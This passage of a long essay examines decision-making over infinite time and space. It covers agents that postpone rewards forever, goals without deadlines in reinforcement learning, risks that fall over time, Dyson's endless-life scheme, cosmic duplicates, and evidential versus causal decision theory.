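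Fallenstein and Soares admit that real machines are unlikely to reason about the world with formal proofs. They still expect similar problems in machines that reason in other ways, because the informal argument for waiting requires only that a machine trust its successor enough. A system that used probabilities instead of proofs had almost the same problem.

### Working forever for a longer holiday

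Hutter describes an agent that postpones its reward forever, even though it doesn't rely on a successor's proofs. In an example from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent that works for √*l* days in a row can then take *l* days of holiday, and it earns 1 unit of reward for each day of holiday and none for work. An agent that lives for 110 days does best to work for 10 days and then take 100 off, while one that lives for 10,100 days should work for 100 and take 10,000 off. The longer the agent lives, the later its holiday should start. If it picks the act that is best for arbitrarily long lives, it works every day and its total reward is 0. Hutter had already noted in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that the agent does exactly what we want with a finite lifetime but fails with an infinite one.

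The agent could do well over an endless life under these rules. For example, it could work for 1 day and take 1 off, work for 2 and take 4 off, work for 3 and take 9 off, and so on. After ten rounds, it would have had 385 days of holiday out of 440, or 87.5 per cent, and the share would approach 100 per cent as the rounds continued. No plan has a higher long-run average reward. The agent actually gets no holiday because each day it takes the first step of a new, longer plan and never reaches the days off in any of them.

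### When to stop

The immortal with the bounded wine can choose a plan whose value is within some small distance ε of the limit, and keep to it. This rule has to apply to whole plans, because if she could instead take any act that kept a nearly perfect result within reach, she could wait every day. However long she had waited, she could still get as close to 1 as she liked by waiting longer. If she chooses day 100, she will notice on that day that one more day would add about 0.0001. This is no reason to change her mind, since she already accepted a loss of up to 0.01.

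Settling for a nearly optimal policy also helps when a best policy exists but is hard to find. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, point out that an optimal agent may need to know whether two acts are exactly tied, which can be very hard to determine. An agent that only has to be within ε of the best doesn't need to know this. They use this fact to construct a version of AIXI with discounted rewards and an infinite horizon that is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess about what to do and eventually settle on an answer.

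With McGee's bets, however, getting very close to the limit means almost certainly losing money. The first *k* bets have a total expected gain of 2 − 1/2ᵏ dollars, so the limit is 2 dollars. The first bet alone is worth 1.50, with an even chance of winning 3 dollars and practically no chance of losing anything. The first ten bets are worth about 1.999, but they have a 99.8 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar and about a 0.1 per cent chance of winning 3,069. Many people would prefer to stop after the first bet, even if they don't usually mind taking risks.

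The unbounded wine's quality has no upper limit to approach, but the immortal can *satisfice* by deciding what quality would be good enough and opening the bottle when the wine reaches it. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a higher one would have given her better wine, but this objection is weak because it applies to every possible choice. A rule against choosing an option when a better one is available would forbid all her options, including leaving the bottle closed. She can still be criticised for setting a very low threshold when a higher one would have no drawback for her.

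A threshold is risky if she is wrong about the wine. If she waits for a quality of 0.99 and the wine never gets above 0.9, she will wait forever. A deadline doesn't have this problem, since every date eventually arrives. She could combine the two by opening the bottle when the quality reaches 0.99 or on day 1,000, whichever comes first. For the man in Purgatory, any deadline is infinitely better than none, and choosing between a thousand deals and a million matters much less.

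If she expects to reconsider every day, she also needs a way to bind herself. She could give the bottle to a friend with instructions to serve it on day 100, but then she can't respond to news, such as a discovery that the wine is about to improve much faster. If she keeps the right to postpone whenever there is a good reason, she could keep postponing forever, because there is a good reason every day. She could instead let herself postpone at most seven times, by no more than a year each time. She would then have some room to respond to news and still be certain to drink the wine.

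## Reaching a good state and keeping it forever

The immortal with the wine needs only one good moment, because nothing that happens after she drinks it can change how good it was. A health agency that wants to eradicate a disease has a harder task, because it needs to reach a day without cases and then keep the disease from ever returning. A *final good state* is a condition that a goal requires the world to reach and then keep forever.

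### Four goals with no deadline

The agency might have any of these goals:

| Goal | For the disease | Can a finite record prove success? | Can a finite record prove failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach once | There is a day without cases | Yes | No |
| Never leave | The disease is already gone, and no case ever occurs again | No | Yes |
| Reach and stay | From some day on, no case ever occurs | No | No |
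| Return forever | Days without cases never stop coming | No | No |

The agency can confirm that it has reached its goal once as soon as it sees a day without cases, but it can never confirm that it won't, because the first such day may still come after ten thousand years of cases. The reverse is true of keeping the disease away forever, since a single new case shows that it has returned, but it may still return after ten thousand years without one.

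No finite record can show whether either of the last two goals has been met. Suppose outbreaks occur on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. There are infinitely many clear days, and they make up nearly all of time, but the disease never goes away for good. On day 5,000, the records are identical to those from a world in which the outbreak on day 1,000 was the last. A goal with a deadline, such as no cases in the next 100 days, avoids these problems because the agency will know after 100 days whether it has met the goal.

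### Which of these goals an agent can learn to meet

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that the lack of a deadline limits what an agent can learn by trial and error. LTL (linear temporal logic) adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Keeping a pole balanced is an "always" goal, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is an "eventually always" goal.

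They studied a learner that must fix the number of trials without knowing the probabilities in its world. They found it can guarantee that its plan will very probably come close to the best possible chance of success only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether it has met the goal. None of the four goals in the table meets this condition.

A simple version of their proof uses two worlds and two buttons. In one world, each press of the red button has a chance *p* of moving the agent to a good state forever, and each press of the blue button has a chance *p* of moving it to a bad state forever. Otherwise nothing happens. In the other world, the buttons are swapped. Until the agent has seen one of these moves, it can only guess which world it is in. To choose correctly with a probability of at least 1 − δ in both worlds, it needs

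$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

trial presses. For a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly, that is about 1,600 presses if *p* is 1 in 1,000 and about 1.6 million if *p* is 1 in a million. If the agent doesn't know *p*, it can't name a number that is sure to be enough.

With a deadline of 100 presses and a very small *p*, even the correct button would succeed only about once in 10,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong one would barely reduce the chance of success. Without a deadline, the correct button is certain to succeed and the wrong one is certain to fail, however small *p* is.

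Yang and colleagues list several compromises. An algorithm can report how far its plan might be from the best one, although the reported gap may be too large to be useful. An agent that knows the smallest nonzero probability in its world can work out how long to experiment. An agent can also pursue a relaxed goal with an adjustable setting, which matches the real goal only as the setting approaches a limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that the agent can never reach this limit, so it is always pursuing a proxy. The paper also shows that a goal is PAC-learnable if a long enough finite record determines its value to any desired accuracy.

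In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) have the agent guess the smallest probability. It starts at ½, halves the guess at each stage, and demands more accuracy each time. If the true value is 1 in 1,000, the guess is low enough from the tenth stage on. They prove that, with probability 1, there is a stage after which every plan the agent produces is the best possible. This is better than never learning, but the agent can't tell when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the probabilities it is trying to learn.

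They also draw on an older result about worlds with finitely many states and fixed probabilities. For each of the four goals, the best chance of meeting it in such a world equals the best chance of reaching a state from which the agent can meet it with certainty. Which states these are depends only on which moves are possible, not on their exact probabilities. If an agent wants to stay somewhere forever, an unavoidable one-in-a-trillion risk of leaving at each step therefore reduces its chance of success to zero, just as a risk of one half would.

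### Risks with a finite sum

Risks do not have to stay fixed, and a good state can last forever if they fall fast enough. The *hazard rate* *h*ₜ is the chance of losing the state in year *t*, given that it has lasted until then. The chance of never losing it is

$$P=(1-h_1)(1-h_2)(1-h_3)\cdots$$

If no *h*ₜ equals 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + ... is finite. When the risks are small, *P* is about e raised to minus that sum.

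Suppose a world is free of a disease, but the disease has a constant one-in-a-million chance of returning each year. In a second world, the risk starts a thousand times higher, at 0.1 per cent, but falls by 1 per cent of its value each year. The disease is certain to return to the first world eventually, because the constant risks have an infinite sum. The falling risks add up to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, so the second world has about a 90 per cent chance of staying free of the disease forever.

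| Chance of no return within | Constant risk | Falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 93.9% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 90.5% |
| 100,000 years | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 1 million years | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 10 million years | 0.005% | 90.5% |

The falling risk drops below one in a million after about 690 years, but for about the first 100,000 years, the world with the constant risk is more likely to have stayed disease-free. Nearly two thirds of the total falling risk comes in the first century.

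Risks that shrink towards zero are not always enough to give a state a chance of lasting forever. If the risk of losing it is ½ in the first year, ⅓ in the second, ¼ in the third and so on, the chance of it lasting *n* years is 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero. The state is certain to end, but its expected duration, ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ..., is infinite. An agent that wants a long expected duration may therefore strongly favour a state that an agent who wants permanence considers hopeless.

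Ord suggests that the chance of surviving such a series of risks is about 1/ω, an infinitesimal, rather than zero. On the same approach, a constant risk of one in a million leaves a chance of survival so small that it is still infinitesimal when multiplied by ω. An agent could then tell which of two doomed states is closer to permanent, though this would seldom affect a practical decision.

### Backup copies

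*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) describes a way to make risks fall fast enough. Suppose each copy of an archive has an independent 10 per cent chance of being destroyed every year, and the owner replaces missing copies from the survivors. With five copies, the chance of losing them all in the same year is 1 in 100,000. Because this risk stays constant, the archive will eventually disappear.

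Now suppose that the owner starts with one copy and adds another whenever the archive's age doubles. The yearly risk is 0.1 in year 1, 0.01 in years 2 and 3, 0.001 in years 4 to 7, and so on. These risks add up to 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.004 + ... = 0.125, and the archive has about an 88 per cent chance of lasting forever. After a billion years, the owner needs only 30 copies. However, the schedule has to suit the risk. If each copy had a 60 per cent chance of destruction each year, the groups of years would contribute 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and so on, and the sum would be infinite.

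This assumes that nothing destroys every copy at once. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice. If the yearly chance of such an event stays above some fixed positive level, extra copies cannot prevent eventual loss. The system that finds and replaces missing copies can also fail, so it needs backups too. The speed of light allows the number of copies to grow with the cube of time, far faster than the scheme requires, but accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually stop that growth.

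Eubanks (2008) distinguishes between surviving by being many, as in natural selection, and surviving by being smart, as a single civilisation must. A civilisation spread across many planets could do both, as long as no single mistake could affect all of them.

### Arriving sooner or more safely

An agent may have to choose between reaching a good state sooner and having a higher chance of reaching it. Suppose a civilisation can either reach a permanent good state in year 100 with probability 0.90, or prepare more carefully and reach it in year 200 with probability 0.91. Each year in that state is worth 1, and all other years are worth 0. For any year *T* after year 200, the expected total value by year *T* is 0.90(*T* − 100) for the earlier option and 0.91(*T* − 200) for the later one.

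| By year | Early plan | Later plan |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 810 | 728 |
| 9,200 | 8,190 | 8,190 |
| 100,000 | 89,910 | 90,818 |

The later plan is ahead in every year after year 9,200, so it wins under the overtaking criterion, and its hyperreal lead is 0.01ω − 92. If the extra century raised the probability by only one in a million, the later plan would still win, but it would take the lead only after about 90 million years.

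Discounting instead favours the early plan if the rate of pure time preference is above about 0.011 per cent a year. Palasamudram and colleagues report a proof that no translation of a "reach once" goal into discounted rewards always preserves even the nearly best plans. A late arrival fully satisfies the original goal but earns less discounted reward than an early one.

If the good state won't last forever, how much is lost by waiting depends on what ends it. Suppose the yearly risk of losing the state is one in a million, starting on arrival. Waiting doesn't shorten the good period, so the later plan is better, with an expected 910,000 good years against 900,000 for the early plan. But if the energy supply will run out in year 5,000 whenever the civilisation arrives, the early plan is better, with an expected 4,410 good years against 4,368.

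The example also assumes that the civilisation knows its chances. To distinguish a success rate of 0.91 from one of 0.90 with reasonable confidence, it would need more than ten thousand trials of each plan, and it may get only one trial in total. If each further century of preparation was expected to improve its chances slightly, the civilisation could also keep postponing forever.

### Endless life on finite energy

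Physics may not allow any good state to last forever. But in 1979, Freeman Dyson argued that life could continue without end on a finite supply of energy. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, explain his argument before criticising it. Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on a being's structure, not its material. A being could then move into ever colder bodies. At half the temperature, it would live at half the speed without noticing any change.

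Let *T* now be the being's temperature. The being has experiences at a rate proportional to *T* and uses energy at a rate proportional to *T*², so the energy each moment of experience uses is proportional to *T*. If successive moments use 1, ½, ¼ and so on units of energy, infinitely many of them use only 2 units in total.

The difficulty is waste heat. As a body cools, the most heat it can radiate falls in proportion to *T*³, which is faster than its heat production falls. Below some temperature, it could not get rid of its heat while living continuously. Dyson's solution was hibernation, since a sleeping body can go on radiating while producing almost no heat. If temperature falls as *t*^−*p*, where *t* is time, and the share of time awake falls at the same rate, then

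$$\text{experience}\propto\int t^{-2p}\,dt,\qquad \text{energy}\propto\int t^{-3p}\,dt$$

From any starting date onward, the total experience is infinite if *p* is at most ½, and the total energy is finite if *p* is more than ⅓. Any value of *p* above ⅓ and up to ½ therefore gives endless experience on finite energy. Dyson used *p* = ⅜ as an example. He estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

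Ord argues that this would be a poor kind of infinity. Suppose someone is awake for one year at a time, with sleeps of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... years in between. She is awake for 20 of the first million years and 40 of the first trillion. Her waking time grows logarithmically, so Ord estimates that such a future has value only on the order of log(ω), compared with ω for a life without gaps.

The exact value depends on the schedule. It is logarithmic in ω when *p* = ½, the edge of Dyson's range, and about ω^¼ when *p* = ⅜, his own example. Both values are smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω, so on Ord's theory any real chance of uninterrupted life would be better. But the sleeper would not notice the gaps. If value is located in moments of experience, her life is 1, 1, 1, ... and is worth ω. Ord's low estimate therefore depends on counting by calendar time. It is hard to see why dreamless sleep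 should make her life infinitely worse when she misses nothing by sleeping.

### Krauss and Starkman's objections

If dark energy has a constant density, the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and space contains faint radiation at a constant temperature, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A body can stay colder than this only with a refrigerator, which uses energy. Each moment of experience then requires some minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply can support only finitely many moments.

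Krauss and Starkman argue that the supply of energy that can be collected is finite in any universe that expands forever. A machine for collecting matter can attract it only from a limited region, because the expansion carries everything else away. Collecting radiation wouldn't make the supply infinite, because radiation thins out too quickly.

They also object that hibernation needs a reliable alarm clock. A clock made from a finite amount of matter always has some chance of failing, and if nobody is awake to repair it, the sleep never ends. Backup clocks reduce the risk, but a finite stock of matter limits their number, which may keep the risk per sleep above some fixed level. If so, the risks over endless sleeps add up to infinity. This objection applies even if the universe's expansion does not accelerate.

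A finite stock of matter also means a finite memory. Once the memory is full, a being must either erase something, which uses energy, or repeat old thoughts. Krauss and Starkman do not count endless reshuffling of the same data as life. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that the core of his argument holds if analog computers replace digital ones. But the scheme fails if the universe's expansion continues to accelerate.

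Krauss and Starkman's limits are somewhere between 10⁵⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ years away. A civilisation that lasted even a tiny fraction of that time would have met nearly any goal people actually have, except lasting forever.

### When every state comes back

In 1890, Henri Poincaré proved that a closed mechanical system with finite energy in a finite volume will, from almost any starting state, return as close to that state as we like, infinitely many times. An expanding universe is not confined to a fixed volume, but some physicists argue that constant dark energy makes the region around each observer behave as if it were. Sandberg and Manheim's limit on the information in our reachable region implies that the region has only finitely many possible arrangements. A particular arrangement would take unimaginably long to recur, but it would recur given endless time.

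If every arrangement recurs, the world will, with probability 1, reach each good state and keep returning to it forever, but it has no chance of staying there. These probabilities are the same whatever anyone does, so an agent with any of the four goals would have no reason to prefer one act to another.

An agent can't change the long-run share of time spent in a good state, since that depends on how common good arrangements are among all the arrangements that recur. Good civilisations would be extremely rare, much rarer than Boltzmann brains. An agent can still affect how soon the next good period begins and how long it lasts. Both are reasonable to care about, even if that period will eventually end and later recur.

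### What dark energy measurements imply

The arguments from a constant background temperature and from recurrence both assume constant dark energy. Dark energy's ratio of pressure to energy density, *w*, is −1 if its density is constant. Above −1, dark energy thins out as space expands, and below −1 it becomes denser. Rippentrop, Ishak and Gonzalez (2026), in *The optimal redshift for dark energy II*, fitted a common formula to several combinations of data:

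$$w(a)=w_0+w_a(1-a)$$

Here *a* is the size of the universe relative to today. They found that *w* was below −1 in the past, with a significance of 3.0 to 3.2 standard deviations, and later rose above −1, with a significance of 3.3 to 3.6. If so, the density of dark energy peaked in the past and is now falling. *Gravitational-Susceptibility Dip Behind DESI's results* (2026) reports that galaxy distances and the microwave background favor changing dark energy by 3.1 standard deviations, or by 2.8 to 4.2 when supernovae are included.

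If dark energy thins out to nothing, the constant background temperature disappears. Dyson's scheme would then escape that objection, but it would still need an alarm clock that never fails. But the evidence concerns the past, and the formula is a poor guide to the distant future. Rippentrop and colleagues caution that the formula is a straight line, which one can extend to future times or even to times "before" the Big Bang.

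With *w*₀ = −0.8 and *w*ₐ = −0.7, for example, the line crosses −1 when the universe was 71 per cent of its present size, close to where their fits typically put the crossing. At twice the present size, *w* is −0.1. At four times, it is 1.3, so the pressure would exceed the energy density, a sign that the line no longer describes anything realistic. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) noted that the possible behaviour of dark energy leaves open many incompatible futures, most of them dead ends for life. A preference of about three standard deviations within one formula does little to narrow them down.

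### A goal that does not depend on forever

An agent can't be sure whether a good state can last forever. If it cares only about permanence, it will prefer a plan whose chance of lasting forever is one in a billion higher over a plan that would bring a billion more good years if nothing lasts forever. A better goal would still favor some plans over others if every good state eventually ends.

If people can repair a loss, the agent could aim to spend a large share of time in the good state. Suppose an eradicated disease has a one-in-a-million chance of returning each year, and once it returns, people have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of eradicating it again. The disease keeps returning, but the world is free of it about 99.9 per cent of the time. Doubling the chance of eradication roughly halves the share of time with the disease. This goal is useless for extinction or any other irreparable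 loss, because if the risk of such a loss is constant, the long-run share of time in the good state is zero whether that state lasts a century or a billion years.

When losses are irreparable, the agent could maximise the probability that the good state lasts until some fixed date. This goal has a deadline, so Yang and colleagues' result allows guarantees for a learner, and people can eventually check whether the goal has been met. But the choice of date can change which risk is preferable. The constant risk of one in a million is better for a target of 1,000 years, while the falling risk is better for a target of a million years. The agent also gets no credit if the good state ends just before the date, and no extra credit if it lasts longer.

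Expected duration counts every good year. Halving a constant risk doubles the expected duration. But if the agent is unsure how low the risk can go, the expectation may be infinite, and tiny chances of enormous durations may then determine every choice.

A sensible compromise is to count expected good years up to a distant fixed date, then check whether other dates give the same answer. If one plan has more expected good years at every plausible date, the agent can choose it without working out the fate of the universe. For the civilisation choosing between years 100 and 200, the better choice depends on whether the date is before or after year 9,200. It should therefore ask how likely a good state is to last well beyond that year, which it can hope to find evidence about.

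## An agent with infinitely many copies

A civilisation that plans for a lasting good state assumes that it matters whether it succeeds. In an infinite universe, some civilisations just like it may succeed and others may fail, whatever it does. Similarly, a lifeguard who sees a swimmer in trouble may have infinitely many near-duplicates, of whom infinitely many will swim out and infinitely many will stay in their chairs.

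### Why there would be duplicates

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin reach this conclusion from two premises in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. The first is that space is infinite, so it contains infinitely many regions of any given size. They derive this from inflation, the theory that space expanded extremely fast before the Big Bang as we know it.

The second premise is that only finitely many histories can occur in a finite region over a finite time. A history here lists what each small part of the region contains at each moment. In quantum mechanics, histories that differ too little interfere with each other and do not count as separate possibilities. Classical physics would allow infinitely many histories, because two histories could differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

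Any history that breaks no exact law, such as the conservation of energy, has some chance of occurring. If the regions develop independently, each such history occurs in infinitely many of them with probability 1. Similarly, someone who rolled a die forever would almost certainly get infinitely many runs of a hundred sixes, although the chance that any particular hundred rolls are all sixes is about 1 in 10⁷⁸.

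Infinitely many regions therefore contain a lifeguard who has lived the same life up to the moment of choice. Knobe and colleagues work out what share of these lifeguards swim by counting the cases inside a sphere and letting the sphere grow. The share approaches the probability that quantum mechanics gives to swimming, so if that probability is two thirds, two thirds of the duplicates swim.

All this depends on space being infinite, which present measurements leave open, and on matter varying randomly from region to region. Endless time could also produce duplicates. In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) points out that random fluctuations that went on forever would produce Boltzmann brains and, eventually, a near-copy of our whole galaxy. He doubts that the copy of you in it would be you, especially if it arose by chance.

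### Every History

In *Every History*, Knutzen argues that nobody in such a universe can make the world as a whole better or worse. His example is Ayumi, who needs help that an agent could easily give. The argument has four steps.

1. The universe contains every physically possible finite history.
2. No act affects which of these histories occur, or how often.
3. The moral quality of the whole world depends on its overall pattern of histories.
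4. So no act affects the moral quality of the whole world.

Suppose the agent's duplicates help Ayumi's duplicates two thirds of the time. Physical laws set that ratio, and one more act of help does not change it. Helping this Ayumi makes what Knutzen calls a local difference but no global difference, since she would otherwise be worse off but the ratio would be the same.

The argument requires that some of the agent's duplicates choose differently, but not that every possible history occurs. If only 95 per cent of possible histories occurred, the agent still could not change the pattern. Knutzen limits the argument to options that the agent might really take, and he sees no reason to think that the histories in which her duplicates choose differently are missing.

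Infinitarian paralysis, by contrast, comes from the arithmetic of infinite totals. If infinitely many people existed but only one ever needed help, the totals would be infinite whether or not she got it, but helping her would change which histories occur. A better method of adding would not answer Knutzen, because he grants, for the sake of argument, that some method correctly ranks helping Ayumi above ignoring her. He asks why someone who takes the point of view of the whole universe should care. Histories in which Ayumi is helped and histories in which she is ignored both occur anyway, so in his view the agent's choice only settles which kind of history the agent is in.

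He draws three conclusions. The first is that our lives are globally insignificant, though they can still be full of worthwhile projects and relationships. The second is that any principle requiring us to promote value must refer to value "around here", because nobody can improve the universe as a whole. "Here" could include everything we could ever affect. The third is that this restriction also applies to theories that reject consequentialism but include a duty to do some good.

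His third conclusion is that Every History poses a serious, though not necessarily decisive, challenge to *impersonal consequentialism*, which judges acts by their results for the whole universe and favours no location. He gives the example of human extinction. Under Every History, humanity dies out in the Ice Age in some regions and survives for billions of years in others, so it is unclear why the result in our own region should matter from the universe's point of view. Knutzen thinks other views can more easily explain why it matters. Samuel Scheffler, for example, holds that people have reason to care about humanity's survival because they love humanity and because their own projects depend on it.

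### Helping this Ayumi

If the agent helps, Ayumi is better off and nobody is worse off, so the world is better by the Pareto principle. Her duplicates' good fortune doesn't benefit her, because they are different people.

Suppose first that there are only 999 other Ayumis, and that 666 of them get help whatever the agent does. If the agent helps too, 667 Ayumis get help. With infinitely many Ayumis, the agent's help still means that one more person gets help and no one loses it, even though the number helped and their share of the total stay the same.

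Step 3 of the argument leaves this person out because it treats two worlds as equally good if they have the same pattern of histories, regardless of who occupies which place in that pattern. This is unrestricted anonymity, which conflicts with Pareto, so anyone who keeps Pareto already has a reason to reject step 3.

Knutzen replies to the appeal to Pareto that impersonal consequentialism gives no special weight to the agent's location. But an impartial agent can care about all the Ayumis equally and still help this one because she is the only one within reach. It is also misleading to say that the agent merely chooses which history to be in. If the agent refuses, she leaves this Ayumi without help rather than moving to a region where Ayumi was already going to be without it.

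This seems a good answer for the lifeguard and for anyone else who can help existing people. It is weaker for choices that change who will ever live, such as those affecting extinction, because Pareto over people does not rank them. To cover these choices, one has to compare positions in space-time, or "people at times" as Jonsson does.

### Goals that are already settled

Many goals concern something other than a particular person. Knobe and colleagues sort people's concerns by what they are about, and how an infinite universe affects a goal depends heavily on the goal's form.

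| What the agent wants | Example | If every possible finite history occurs infinitely often |
|---|---|---|
| Such a thing exists somewhere | Somebody writes this novel | Already true |
| Such a thing exists nowhere | Nobody tortures anyone | Already false |
| Only one such thing exists | This painting has no equal | Already false |
| As many as possible exist | The world has more goldfinches | Infinitely many, whatever anyone does |
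| A larger share of cases go well | More of the Ayumis get help | Physical laws set the share |
| This person or place does well | My daughter stops crying | Still open |

An agent whose only aim is that no torture happens anywhere has no reason to prevent any particular case, because torture will still happen elsewhere. If she aims instead to keep these particular prisoners from being tortured, she has as much reason to act as she would in a small universe. A father who comforts his daughter does not care less about her because other girls just like her are crying elsewhere. The owner of the painting can ask whether it has to be unique in the whole universe, or only within 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs.

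"Already true" applies only to things that are physically possible and happen within a finite region and time, so it doesn't cover a good state that lasts forever. If each region independently faces a constant risk of losing that state, it lasts forever in none of them, even if there are infinitely many. If the risk instead falls fast enough to give each region a 90 per cent chance of keeping the state forever, infinitely many regions will keep it.

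According to *Seq Rerun For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay that in a big universe it makes more sense to care whether the people we can influence are happy than whether certain people exist in our area, because those people exist somewhere anyway. But a happier version of each person we could help also exists somewhere, so the argument requires a reason to treat the two cases differently. One such reason is that help benefits a particular person, whereas not creating a person leaves nobody worse off.

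The argument also assumes that another copy of a happy life adds little. Schwitzgebel disagrees. He imagines a goldfish that has a very short memory and exactly the same pleasant experiences on every lap of its pool. Stopping it after one lap would deprive it of something good, even though the next lap would only repeat the first. He concludes that repetition adds value, though perhaps less than the first occurrence did. The example is less convincing for duplicates, because the goldfish already exists and wants to go on, while a duplicate that never comes to exist is not deprived of anything.

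### What a choice says about the copies

The lifeguard cannot affect her distant duplicates, but they think as she does, so her choice may tell her something about theirs. Two decision theories disagree about whether this should influence her. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it is likely to bring about. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates it by how good the world is likely to be, given that the agent performs it:

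$$V(A)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid A)\,u(o)$$

Suppose she is unsure whether 90 per cent or 10 per cent of people exactly like her swim, and gives the two figures equal probability. If she swims, she should become 90 per cent confident in the higher figure and expect 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of her duplicates to swim. If she stays in her chair, the same reasoning gives 18 per cent. Her choice does not cause this difference, so it is irrelevant under causal decision theory, but it matters under evidential decision theory, and it concerns infinitely many swimmers.

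The difference disappears if she already knows the ratio, say because she is certain that physics makes two thirds of her duplicates swim. Her own choice then gives her no further evidence about how many do. Every History is therefore compatible with evidential decision theory, because the laws may fix the ratio and her choice may still be evidence of what it is. But her choice matters as evidence only while she doesn't know the ratio, and it would stop mattering in this way if she learned enough about people like herself.

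Knobe and colleagues describe a novelist who must choose between working and watching television. They note that working would raise the expected share of his counterparts who work, but side with causal decision theory and think it would be a mistake to work for that reason.

Schwitzgebel questions whether causal decision theory keeps the stakes finite. If someone raises her hand, light reflected from it travels into space and changes the paths of other particles. If time is endless and the effects never die out, they will eventually trigger a detector in a distant galaxy and lead to an astronomer winning a prize. They will also cause infinitely many deaths and prevent infinitely many others. He concludes that an agent who adds up all her effects gets no usable total.

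He also rejects treating the distant effects of two acts as equal in expectation and subtracting them, because the ordinary rules of algebra can fail for infinite sums. That objection applies to subtracting one infinite total from another, but not to Tarsney and Wilkinson's method, which subtracts at each location before adding. Effects the agent cannot predict, like those on Boltzmann brains, then cancel.

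### The Evidentialist's Wager

An agent who thinks causal decision theory is probably right may still have to take the copies into account. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruistic agent who is unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right should usually do what the evidential theory recommends, because her correlated counterparts raise the stakes only under that theory.

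They use an altruistic version of Newcomb's problem, a standard test case in decision theory. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, predicted that the agent would take only box B. Otherwise box B is empty. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes.

Under causal decision theory, taking both boxes saves one more life, because their contents no longer depend on what she does. Under evidential decision theory, the expected value of taking only box B is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and that of taking both is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, so taking only box B is better by 8.8 lives.

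Now suppose that *n* agents, including her, face separate problems of this kind and always choose alike. The evidential lead rises to 8.8*n* lives, while the causal lead of taking both boxes remains 1. If she weights each theory by her confidence in it, with confidence *p* in the evidential one, she should take one box when

$$8.8\,n\,p>1-p$$

| Confidence in evidential decision theory | Agents needed |
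|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 114 |
| 1 in a million | 113,637 |
| 1 in a billion | About 114 million |

The agents need not match perfectly. At 1 per cent confidence, MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 other agents would be enough even if her choice raised the chance that each would choose the same way by only 1 per cent. In an infinite universe, a large enough region contains as many such agents as the argument requires, so any confidence above zero is enough.

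MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging between decision theories, which may seem odd because one theory might simply be correct. They imagine a book from the future that proves which theory is right and costs 5 dollars. Each theory on its own implies that buying the book is a waste of money, because the agent could save the 5 dollars and act on that theory at once. But refusing to buy it seems reckless when lives are at stake. They admit that hedging leads to a regress, since the agent may also be unsure how to hedge, and then unsure how to handle that uncertainty. They assume that this problem has a solution but do not offer one.

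### Which copies count

Some agents elsewhere may tend to do the opposite of what she does. Others may choose as she does but have opposite goals. MacAskill and colleagues describe an evil twin who faces a similar choice with half as much money at stake. He gives his winnings to a charity that undoes the work of hers, so his existence halves the evidential stakes.

They think such cases are rare and would exactly balance the rest only by a striking coincidence. But in a universe with every possible history, even a rare type of agent occurs infinitely often. The evidence then points to gains for infinitely many people and losses for infinitely many others, and the total depends on the order in which we add them up.

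MacAskill and colleagues therefore count outward from the agent and prefer the act with the higher expected value in every region beyond some size. This method favors taking one box if agents who resemble her outnumber agents who do the opposite in every large enough region. But if the same people, with the same lives, were rearranged so that those whom the opposite agents save were always closer to her, the method would favor taking both boxes. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Pareto, but answer that anyone who wants to avoid the widespread incomparability that Askell derived from Pareto will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

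The infinite version also makes the agent fanatical about decision theories. Suppose box A contains a billion doses and box B contains either two billion or none. Evidential decision theory again recommends taking only box B. An agent who sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that she is wrong about causal decision theory would have to leave the billion doses in box A, although she is almost certain that a billion people would die for nothing. That is a good reason to reject hedging without limit. It does not settle what someone with 10 per cent confidence in the evidential theory should do, and MacAskill and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on hedging being right.

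The wager also assumes altruism. The father who cares only about his own daughter gains nothing from evidence that other fathers are comforting theirs, so on either theory the copies give him no additional reason to act.

### Acting as a class

Bostrom uses the copies to argue against paralysis. Even if one agent can do only a finite amount of good, infinitely many copies of her can together do an infinite amount. His *class action* rule therefore evaluates what all her copies do. He calls this scattered group "YOU" and suggests that it might include every decision process similar enough to hers. Another version of the rule evaluates what would happen if everyone accepted a moral principle.

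Class action cannot end paralysis on its own, because the world contains infinite good and infinite bad whatever the group does. Bostrom combines class action with value density, an average that infinitely many evenly spread people can change, though one person can't.

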